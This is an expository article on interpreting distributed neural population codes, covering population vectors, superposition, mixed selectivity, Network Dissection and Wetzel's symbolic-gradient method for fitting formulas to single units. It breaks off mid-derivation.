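# Interpreting distributed neural population codes: why one formula per unit is not enough, and whether disentangling or bottlenecks help

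## What population codes and symbolic explanations are

A population code represents a quantity in the joint activity of many neurons, so that no single neuron represents it alone. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how brains steer movements and locate stimuli. Artificial neural networks often store what they learn in a similar way. A symbolic explanation of a network is a short formula, like one a physicist might write, for something the network computes. The obvious way to get such a formula is to take one neuron at a time, which suits a population code poorly because the quantity is spread across many neurons.

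### Units, layers and readouts

An artificial network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit is a single number that depends on the network's input. To compute it, the network multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

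$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ are the numbers from the previous layer, $w_{ji}$ the weights and $b_j$ the bias of unit $j$. A biological neuron also counts as a unit if we describe it by its firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it produces per second. That description ignores the exact timing of the impulses, which carries information in some sensory systems.

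A layer's activity vector is the list of all its units' activities for one input. With 1,000 units, the vector has 1,000 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with 1,000 axes.

A tuning curve plots the activity of one unit against a property of the input, such as the direction in which something moves. A readout is a function that takes the activity vector and returns an estimate of the property. The simplest readouts are linear, meaning they multiply each activity by a fixed number and add the results. A successful readout shows that the information is present in the population, but not that later layers use it.

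### Local, sparse and dense codes

The simplest way to represent items is to give each one its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) called this a local representation and contrasted it with a distributed one, in which each item involves many units and each unit takes part in many items. *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives the computer keyboard as an example of a local representation, since each letter has its own key. The ASCII code used inside the computer is distributed, because it represents each character as a pattern of seven binary digits (A is 1000001) and no single digit means "A".

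Suppose each of $n$ units is either on or off. A local code can hold at most $n$ items. A dense code, in which about half the units are on at a time, can use every possible pattern, and there are $2^n$ of those. Sparse codes lie between the two. If exactly $k$ units are on for each item, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose $k$ units out of $n$:

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

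The gaps are very large even for small populations. The last two columns of the table follow Földiák's comparison of the three codes.

| Code | Units on for each item | Items that $n$ units can hold | With $n = 100$ | Items it can show at once | Generalisation from one item to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | $n$ | 100 | no limit | none |
| Sparse | a few, here 5 | $\binom{n}{5}$ | about 75 million | several | good |
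| Dense | about half | $2^n$ | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | one | good |

Local codes are wasteful because most of their units are off most of the time. A binary unit that is on with probability $p$ conveys $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average. This is one bit if the unit is on half the time and about 0.08 bits if it is on 1% of the time.

Hinton and his co-authors concluded from this that less specific units can give a more precise code, an approach they called coarse coding. For example, each unit might switch on whenever a dot on a plane lies inside that unit's circular zone. As the dot moves, the pattern of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones overlap more, so the dot crosses more edges and the population distinguishes more positions. With $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to $n r^{k-1}$, so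 doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. Coarse coding works only when few items are present at once, because the pattern doesn't separate two dots well if they fall inside the same zones.

Dense codes have drawbacks too. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that decoding one may require the whole population, and that superimposed patterns become ambiguous. Most of the capacity also goes unused, because a separate pattern for every moment of a lifetime would take only about 40 extra neurons. Földiák and Endres regard sparse codes as the favourable compromise. Földiák reads the recordings from visual cortex as evidence that brains use sparse codes, but he leaves open how sparse the codes are.

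Capacity aside, local codes are attractive to anyone who wants to explain a network because a unit that stands for one thing is easy to name. Hinton and colleagues granted that a distributed pattern seems harder to name, but they warned that a local scheme can give an illusory sense of understanding if the whole pattern of interacting units produces the network's behavior. Artificial networks add further complications, including polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

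### The population vector

The classic example of a population code comes from the motor cortex, in neurons that help control the arm. By 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues had recorded these neurons in monkeys that reached from a central button to one of eight lit targets around it. The neurons had broad tuning curves. A typical cell fired fastest for reaches in one direction, called its preferred direction, and its firing rate fell roughly as a cosine as the reach turned away from that direction. The researchers found no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions, yet the monkeys aimed accurately. A larger follow-up, *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), described a code by which 475 such cells could uniquely determine the direction of a reach.

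Their readout is the population vector. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing from a baseline. The estimate is the sum of these arrows.

Four units are enough to show the arithmetic. Let them have preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let each have the activity

$$r_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(s-\theta_i)\big)$$

where $s$ is the direction of the stimulus and $\theta_i$ the preferred direction of the unit. A stimulus at 30 degrees gives the activity vector (0.866, 0.5, 0, 0). The preferred directions, as arrows of length one, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the weighted sum is

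$$0.866\,(1,0)+0.5\,(0,1)+0\,(-1,0)+0\,(0,-1)=(0.866,\ 0.5)$$

The angle of this arrow is $\arctan(0.5/0.866)$, which is 30 degrees. For any direction $s$, the activity of the 0-degree unit minus that of the 180-degree unit equals $\cos s$, and the activity of the 90-degree unit minus that of the 270-degree unit equals $\sin s$. These two values determine the direction, so a linear readout recovers the arrow exactly, and one further step converts the arrow to an angle.

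The activity of a single unit does not determine the direction. The 0-degree unit has activity 0.866 for a stimulus at either 30 or 330 degrees, and zero for half of all directions. Its activity also depends on the strength of the stimulus. If a fainter stimulus at 30 degrees halves every activity, the population vector becomes half as long but still points to 30 degrees. An observer who knew only the 0-degree unit's activity and tuning curve would read 0.433 and conclude that the stimulus was at about 64 or 296 degrees.

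The code fails where the table above indicates it will. If one stimulus is at 30 degrees, another is at 150, and their effects add, the activities are 0.866, 1, 0.866 and 0. The population vector then points to 90 degrees, where there is no stimulus. This failure is partly due to the readout. A single stimulus at 90 degrees would give different activities (0, 1, 0 and 0), so a better readout could tell the two situations apart.

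House crickets sense the direction of slow air currents with a code very close to this four-unit one. They use four neurons whose preferred directions are about 90 degrees apart and whose tuning curves are shaped like a cosine with its negative half set to zero.

### How symbolic regression finds a formula

The formula for each unit was known in the example, but an investigator studying a trained network or a brain has only measurements. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary regression fixes the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it, while symbolic regression searches over the form as well. Scientists did this by hand long before computers. Kepler, for example, used thirty years of observations to find his law that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius.

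Most programs represent a formula as an expression tree. *DIGEST* (2026), a paper on language models for symbolic regression, defines this as a tree with operators at its internal nodes and variables or constants at its leaves. The tree for $3.2 + x_1$ has three nodes, with a plus sign at the top and 3.2 and $x_1$ below it. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, uses the number of nodes as the default measure of complexity. He lets users replace this measure because, he argues, simplicity depends on the reader. A function that is familiar to a particle physicist may confuse someone who studies fluids.

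Cranmer's program, PySR, searches by imitating evolution. It starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random expressions. At each step it draws 12 expressions from a population, usually picks the fittest, and randomly mutates a copy. A mutation might swap a plus for a minus, rescale a constant, insert a node or replace a whole branch with a single variable. Occasionally the program uses crossover instead, where two expressions exchange branches. The new expression replaces the oldest in the population rather than the worst, to keep the search from settling too early on one form. Between rounds PySR simplifies the expressions and tunes their constants by numerical optimisation. It simplifies sparingly because a useless expression can mutate into a useful one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals zero, but one mutation turns it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

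The output is a list, with the most accurate expression found at each level of complexity. The expressions that no other candidate beats on both counts at once make up the Pareto front. Take the 0-degree unit from the example, measured evenly over all directions, and compare five candidate formulas for its tuning curve:

| Candidate | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $0.318$ | 1 | 0.149 |
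| $\cos(s)$ | 2 | 0.250 |
| $0.5\cos(s)$ | 4 | 0.125 |
| $\max(0,\cos(s))$ | 4 | 0 |
| $0.318+0.5\cos(s)$ | 6 | 0.024 |

Among these five, the front consists of the constant 0.318 and the exact formula. The plain cosine drops out because the constant is both shorter and more accurate. If the user had not allowed "max", the exact formula would be missing, and the front would instead consist of the constant, $0.5\cos(s)$ and the six-node expression. The best short formula therefore depends on the allowed operations as much as on the unit.

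According to *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), the number of candidate expressions grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and the search problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Even so, evolutionary search remains highly competitive. A newer approach uses language models, which were trained on text containing many formulas. One tool in the software package *TNLearn* (2026) has a language model propose whole formulas, without searching over trees, and then fits their constants numerically.

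### Mechanism and function

In one sense, every unit in an artificial network already has a formula that can be written down without a search: the weighted sum at the start of this section. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) distinguishes two aims of interpretation that are often conflated. A mechanistic interpretation describes how a network carries out its computation, while a functional interpretation describes the concept by which the network relates input to output. A concept here is a quantity that a person could name or write as a formula.

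In one of Wetzel's experiments, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and a single output unit learns to decide whether $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ is greater than 1. The mechanical formula for a unit in the second hidden layer is easy to state in terms of the first layer's outputs. Written in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$, it contains 1,000 nested terms and about 4,000 constants, and the whole network has about a million constants. The expression $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ is much shorter, with nine nodes if the squares are written as products. Wetzel recovered it from the output unit with a symbolic search that compares gradients, the directions in which a function rises fastest.

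The million constants specify the computation completely but reveal almost nothing about its purpose. The nine-node expression shows the purpose but doesn't describe the weights, and many networks with different weights would share the same expression.

Wetzel's method also succeeded partly because he applied it to an output unit. A network trained to answer one yes-or-no question has to combine its answer in one output unit, so a formula for that unit is a formula for the learned concept. Hidden layers don't have to represent a concept in one unit. In the four-unit example, even a perfect formula for one unit would not give the direction of the stimulus. Wetzel acknowledges that his framework cannot capture information that several neurons share. He expects it to be more useful for disentangled units, each of which varies with one underlying factor, and in bottleneck layers, which force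 information through a few units. A trained network may not have either. When a network spreads a concept over many units, how much do formulas for single units miss? Do disentangling and bottlenecks recover what is missed, or do they only produce a different network that is easier to explain?

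## Five ways information can be spread across units

Researchers use the word "distributed" for several arrangements that have little in common except that each involves more than one unit. They differ in how much we can learn from a formula for a single unit, so the table names five of them separately, each with an example small enough to work by hand. A real network can use several at once, even in the same layer.

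| Code | Example, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the activities of two units | What one unit reveals | How to recover the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | ten units, each equal to the concept $c$ plus noise | $c$, with some noise | average the units |
| Rotated | $h_1=(u-v)/\sqrt2,\ h_2=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ | a mixture of $u$ and $v$ | a weighted sum |
| Superposed | three features along three directions in two units | a mixture of two or three features | a weighted sum and a threshold, if few features are active |
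| Curved | $h_1=\cos\theta,\ h_2=\sin\theta$ | two candidate angles | a nonlinear function of both units |
| Joint | $h_1=a,\ h_2=b$, where the concept is whether the bits $a$ and $b$ differ | nothing about the concept | a nonlinear function of both units |

### Copied and rotated codes

A copied code is the easiest to interpret. If ten units each carry $c$ plus independent noise, any one of them gives a fair estimate of $c$, and averaging all ten cuts the noise variance to a tenth. A formula for one unit is therefore also a formula for the concept. But examining one unit does not show that nine others carry the same information, so an investigator who switches it off and sees no change in the output may wrongly conclude that the network does not use $c$.

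Some training methods encourage networks to copy information across units. Dropout, for instance, switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information into just enough units to withstand the loss of that fraction. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits with dropout fractions of 10, 20 and 30%, and then switched off more and more units. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost almost no accuracy until the fraction switched off exceeded the dropout fraction used in training, and then lost it quickly, as expected if they had made just enough copies.

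A rotated code has no more concepts than units, but the concepts don't line up with individual units. In the two-unit example from the table, the activities are (0.707, 0.707) when $u=1$ and $v=0$, and (−0.707, 0.707) when $u=0$ and $v=1$, so the second unit has the same activity in both cases. The two units together still determine both concepts, since $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2 = u$ and $(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2 = v$. A symbolic search on the second unit would find the formula $(u+v)/\sqrt2$, which is short and exact but isolates neither concept.

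An investigator needs to know the rotation's angle to undo it, but can't always determine the angle from the activity alone. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the cloud of activity vectors looks the same at every angle.

Face-selective neurons in the brain may use something close to a rotated code. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Chang and Tsao found that these neurons encode a face by its position in a space with about 50 shared axes, and that each neuron's response is a linear projection within that space.

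### Superposition

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still store three features if their directions overlap, and the least crowded arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features have values $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the activity vector is $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$. The simplest readout for a feature is the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so active features interfere with the readout of an inactive one, making it differ from zero. Setting negative readouts to zero removes some of this interference.

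| Active features, each with value 1 | Activity of the two units | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the threshold corrects the readout completely. With two equally active features, the readout identifies the right pair but at half strength. With three, the features cancel out and the layer's activity is the same as when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

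Pairs of unequal strength cause a milder problem. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 2 has value 0.4, their readouts are 0.8 and −0.1, so the threshold deletes feature 2. A better readout would help here. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain this with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. If each colour contains at most two of the three, each point in the plane stands for exactly one colour. Without that restriction, a dark red made of only one third red has the same coordinates as a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. However, the restriction excludes salmon and white.

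Neither unit is much use alone. The first unit's activity is $f_1-0.5f_2-0.5f_3$ and the second's is $0.866\,(f_2-f_3)$. The second unit is silent whenever features 2 and 3 are equally strong, including when nothing is active or only feature 1 is.

Superposition pays off if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose each of the three features is on with probability $p$, independently of the others, and has value 1 when it is on. The thresholded readout makes a mistake only if at least two features are on together. Two are on with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, which costs a squared error of 0.5, and all three are on with probability $p^3$, which costs 3. The expected error is therefore

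$$0.5\cdot 3p^2(1-p)+3p^3=1.5p^2+1.5p^3$$

The alternative without overlap is to give two features a unit each and drop the third, always guessing its average value $p$. The expected error is then $p(1-p)$. If each feature is on 1% of the time, this is 0.0099, which is 65 times superposition's expected error of about 0.00015. Superposition's advantage disappears once each feature is on a third of the time.

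This trade-off depends on the threshold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case, in which two features push a single unit in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a threshold, the explained share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A linear readout can therefore fail to recover a feature that the layer stores.

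Much of the current interest in superposition goes back to toy models that Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a hidden layer with fewer units than features and then reconstruct the list, using the readout described above plus an adjustable bias. As Shi and colleagues recount, training gave some features their own dimension, packed others into shared dimensions and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and how important each feature was. The packed features formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Later work found other arrangements. A different training objective favours one large shared block instead, and correlated features can form clusters and rings.

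The toy models left open how many features can be active at once before the readout fails. Ivanitskiy and colleagues answer this for features that are simply on or off, and they ask only that the thresholded readout be positive for exactly the features that are on. For a layer with $d$ units and $n$ features, they prove two kinds of result:

- If the active features are random and the directions overlap little, the readout almost always works with up to about $d/\log n$ active features.
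- If it must work for every possible combination, the limit falls to about $\sqrt d$, even with directions that are spread as evenly as possible.

With 10,000 units and a million features, that comes to about 700 active features in the random case and 100 in the worst case, ignoring constant factors.

Other theoretical work that Shi and colleagues cover fits this pattern. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that a single linear readout that handles every combination of $k$ active features needs nearly $k^2$ units. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity needs closer to $k$ units, up to a logarithmic factor. Storing features also takes fewer units than computing with them. For a fixed number of active features, a layer can store $m$ on-off features using a number of units proportional to $\log m$. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that a network of fixed depth and precision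 needs at least about $\sqrt{m\log m}$ units to be able to compute any requested list of $m$ features of the form "both A and B".

### Curved and joint codes

Copied, rotated and superposed codes all give each concept a direction, and the activity along that direction increases with the concept's value. They can't represent an angle this way, because the code for 359 degrees has to be close to the code for 1 degree. A natural solution is to store the angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$, which traces a circle as $\theta$ changes.

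The four direction-tuned units described earlier are an example. Each unit alone is ambiguous because any weighted sum of the two coordinates, $\alpha\cos\theta+\beta\sin\theta$, is a shifted cosine wave, which takes almost every value at two different angles. Rotating the axes therefore can't produce a unit that identifies the angle. A more complicated unit can't identify it either if its activity varies smoothly with the angle, because the activity has to return to its starting value after a full turn. Averaging can also mislead, since the midpoint between the activities for 0 and 180 degrees is (0, 0), which isn't on the circle and represents no angle.

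Trained networks use such codes, for example when they learn arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. It is not known how common these representations are compared with those that use a single direction.

In a joint code, no single unit carries any information about the concept. The standard example is the exclusive-or of two bits, $a$ and $b$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If one unit stores $a$, another stores $b$, and all four combinations are equally likely, then knowing the value of only one unit leaves the exclusive-or equally likely to be 0 or 1.

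A linear readout of both units fails too. For any weighted sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no threshold can separate the two pairs. The nonlinear readout $h_1+h_2-2h_1h_2$ works, and so does a linear readout if the layer has a third unit with activity $ab$.

It is debatable whether the two units "represent" the exclusive-or. All 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits can be computed from them, and saying the network represents every one would make the claim empty. An investigator therefore also needs evidence that later layers use the exclusive-or in particular.

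Joint codes are also easy to overlook. According to *Representation Biases*, linear features dominate the representations of large language models, while many nonlinear features are only weakly present. A method that looks for what explains most of the variation in activity will tend to miss the nonlinear ones.

### Polysemantic units and mixed selectivity

Both superposition and the rotated code produce polysemantic units. In superposition, a popular explanation for such units, features have overlapping directions. Units then respond to unrelated features, since three features can't each have one of two units to themselves. In the rotated code, both units respond to both $u$ and $v$, even though the two concepts have directions at right angles and don't interfere.

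A rotation can make a unit polysemantic without changing the angles between features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features, not by the responses of the units. Under their definition, the directions must overlap, and one decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

Polysemantic units also appear in networks that have at least as many units as features. In the models Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied, the random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for several features, and training methods that encourage sparse activity then preserved this arrangement. Finding a polysemantic unit therefore doesn't show what caused it. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network.

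Neuroscientists use a similar-sounding term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. Mixed selectivity is linear when the response is a weighted sum of the variables, as in a rotated code, and nonlinear when it isn't, as in a neuron that responds to an object only during one task. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses "mixed selectivity" on its own to mean only the nonlinear kind.

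The best-known evidence comes from Mattia Rigotti and his colleagues (2013), who analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In the recognition task, they judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the recall task, they picked the two objects from a set of three by looking at them in the right order. With four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

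The researchers first asked whether the population carried information missing from each neuron's average response. They added noise to each neuron's activity until its average was the same in both tasks. A decoder that used the whole population could still tell the tasks apart. Its accuracy started at chance, rose as the monkey had more objects to remember, and was higher with more neurons. It had been close to 100% with the original activity. The remaining information was in how the task changed each neuron's response to particular objects. Much as with the exclusive-or, averaging over the objects removes it.

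They then counted the ways a linear readout could sort the 24 conditions into two groups. The base-2 logarithm of that count estimates how many dimensions the activity occupies. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 sortings. The recorded population reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, or almost 17 million sortings.

In the recall task, the number of dimensions fell on trials when the monkey made a mistake, even though both objects' identities could still be decoded. This drop became negligible once the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the mixing. They concluded that nonlinear mixing probably helps the animal choose the right response, although a correlation with errors doesn't prove it.

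The researchers arrived at the figure of 24 by combining neurons recorded at different times and adding artificial neurons, which they made by relabelling the objects in real recordings. Studies also do not always find strong nonlinear mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one.

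Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity do nearly opposite things. Superposition represents many features in a few dimensions and relies on few of those features being active at once. Nonlinear mixing expands a few variables, each of which has a value on every trial, into many dimensions so that a simple readout can compute many functions of them. The unit $ab$ in the exclusive-or example does this on a small scale.

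Mixing also has drawbacks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis in which Orhan and Ma modelled neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. This kind of mixing impaired recovery of the individual stimuli more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did.

### Are single units special?

If every code were rotated at random, each unit would respond to an arbitrary mix of features, and there would be little reason to look for a formula for any single unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this possibility in *Network Dissection*. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to classify scenes, then compared its units with a library of images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to objects.

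Network Dissection marked the image regions where each unit's activity was in its top 0.5%. It then divided the overlap between these regions and a labelled concept by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeded 4%, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. This threshold is lenient, but the labels usually made sense to people. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

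They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer. The rotated layer contains the same information, and the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify scenes as well as before. But the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Earlier research had suggested that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves, and this result contradicts it for AlexNet.

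The test can reveal a rotated code. If training had left the concepts at arbitrary angles to the units, one more random rotation would have made little difference. But if a layer has few detectors before the random rotation, the test can't show why, since a rotated code, superposition and gaps in the library would all look the same. Copies show up only as repeated labels, which don't affect the final score. The test misses curved and joint codes because it compares one unit with one concept at a time.

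The choice of measure also matters. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the inputs that most strongly activated a unit and found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained units. People easily see a theme in a handful of examples, so such themes are weak evidence. A high overlap score in *Network Dissection* is harder to get by chance, and random rotations provide a baseline.

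A unit may match a concept well and still be unimportant to the network. To measure importance, Morcos and colleagues used ablation, which means fixing a unit's activity at zero and recording how much worse the network performs. They compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average across all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, while a unit that is active only for cats scores 1.

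The networks tested did not appear to rely mainly on selective units, since removing more selective units did not consistently do more damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar when units were measured by mutual information, which also counts information about several classes.

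These findings are compatible with *Network Dissection*. A unit can be an excellent cat detector and still be dispensable if other units carry the same information. Ablation can reveal such copies only if the investigator removes units in groups. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the results for single units, but that their ablations of many units together suggested selectivity is beneficial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls the benefit mild. Removing a unit from one of the other codes (rotated, superposed, curved or joint) does some damage, but the amount of damage doesn't show which code it was.

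Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for simpler features, such as edge orientation. Ukita (2018), also discussed in *Selectivity considered harmful*, found that removing units strongly selective for orientation hurt accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones.

Another problem with removing units from a finished network is that the network learned to rely on them during training. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training, adding a term that rewards or penalises class selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances. The same paper presents evidence that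 class-selective units matter for learning early in training, so a unit that seems useless in the finished network may have been useful earlier.

Another approach compares the units of different brains or networks. Many standard comparison methods treat a layer and its rotated version as identical. Khosla and Williams (2024), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced a measure that pairs individual units with similar tuning and allows one unit to split its match among several. It ignores the order of the units but is sensitive to rotation. Its weakness is that it must match every unit, even one with no similar unit in the other network. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) removes that requirement.

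Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used methods of this kind in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* and found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same type of input. This is good evidence against arbitrary rotation, because the units would not have matched if each system's code had been rotated at random. It doesn't show that the shared axes are concepts a person could name, since two systems could each have a unit that responds to the same odd mixture. It also doesn't show what pairs or larger groups of units encode together.

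Shared axes could arise even if nothing favors meaningful ones. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests the hypothesis that they come from the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit separately. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the activity vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the function leaves it unchanged. Rotating a layer's activity before applying the function therefore changes what the network computes, which could lead training to favor some axes over others.

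Of the analyses described here, only the one by Rigotti and his colleagues can reveal a joint code. It makes each neuron's average response the same for every value of a concept, which removes any copied, rotated, superposed or curved code for that concept. Whatever a decoder still finds must lie in how the concept combines with other variables. To detect a curved code, an investigator must follow the activity of the whole population as the concept changes. Superposition is harder still to establish, because the investigator must recover more features than there are units without a list of the features in advance. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to produce such a list.

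## Explaining one unit with one formula

A single-unit formula is most likely to work when one unit carries a whole concept by itself. Even then, fitting a formula to the unit's activity can fail, because the network may store the concept in a distorted form. For example, a unit that helps decide whether a point lies outside an ellipse might compute $x_1^2+2x_2^2$, its exponential, or an S-shaped function of it. All three rank the inputs in the same order, and training is no more likely to produce the shortest formula than the others.

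Some earlier methods reproduced the network's numerical values, including their distortion. For example, *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used an evolutionary search to find expressions for each layer of a network. Wetzel's symbolic-gradient method removes the distortion by comparing the directions of functions' gradients. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) had already used a trained network's gradients, but to break an unknown formula for the data into simpler parts.

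### Matching directions instead of values

Wetzel writes the activity of a unit as

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\phi\big(g(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

where $g$ is the concept and $\phi$ is an unknown invertible function of one variable. Because $\phi$ is invertible, anyone who knew it could recover $g$ from $f$ and $f$ from $g$, so the unit carries full information about the concept and no other information. The gradient of $f$ lists its slopes along each input. By the chain rule,

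$$\nabla f(\mathbf{x})=\phi'\big(g(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\nabla g(\mathbf{x})$$

At any given input, $\phi'$ is a single number that scales the gradient of $g$ but leaves it on the same line, so dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of $\phi$.

The function $g=x_1^2+2x_2^2$ has gradient (2, 2) at the point (1, 0.5). If the unit computes $e^{g}$, its gradient there is about (8.96, 8.96). Dividing each gradient by its length gives (0.707, 0.707) for both. The rival formula $x_1^2+x_2^2$ has gradient (2, 1) at the same point, which becomes (0.894, 0.447), so a search can reject it without knowing $\phi$.

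For a candidate formula $T$ and $n$ inputs, the loss is the mean squared difference between the normalized gradients:

$$L(T)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\|\frac{\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\|\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)\|}-\frac{\nabla T(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\|\nabla T(\mathbf{x}_i)\|}\right\|^2=2-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two gradients at input $i$. The loss is 0 if they always point the same way, 2 if they are always at right angles and 4 if they are always opposite. In the example, the rival formula has a loss of 0.10 at that one point.

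The algorithm has three stages:

1. Train a network to sort inputs into two classes. Its output unit ends with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Wetzel removes the sigmoid after training and takes what remains as $f$.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each data point and normalize it. Wetzel discards points where the classifier's output is within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Extra points without labels can be added at this stage, since computing a gradient requires only the network.
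3. Run the evolutionary search of PySR with the loss above. The program differentiates every candidate, normalizes the result and compares it with the network's gradients. Wetzel allowed the four arithmetic operations, sine and the exponential, in formulas of up to 30 nodes.

The method works best on smooth networks. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has a kink where its gradient jumps. Wetzel found that such kinks disturb the search, so he used a smoother function, ELU, in the hidden layers.

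Removing $\phi$ also means the search can't recover the threshold at which the classifier switches classes. The search also reveals very little about a function of a single variable, because the normalized gradient is either +1 or −1 and all increasing functions fit equally well. For the direction-tuned units described earlier, whose activity depends on one angle, the method would show only where the tuning curve rises and falls.

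Wetzel suggests a second step for networks that predict a number. Suppose a network has learned

$$G(x_1,x_2)=\frac{a}{\exp\big(b\,x_1+c\sin(d\,x_2)\big)+1}$$

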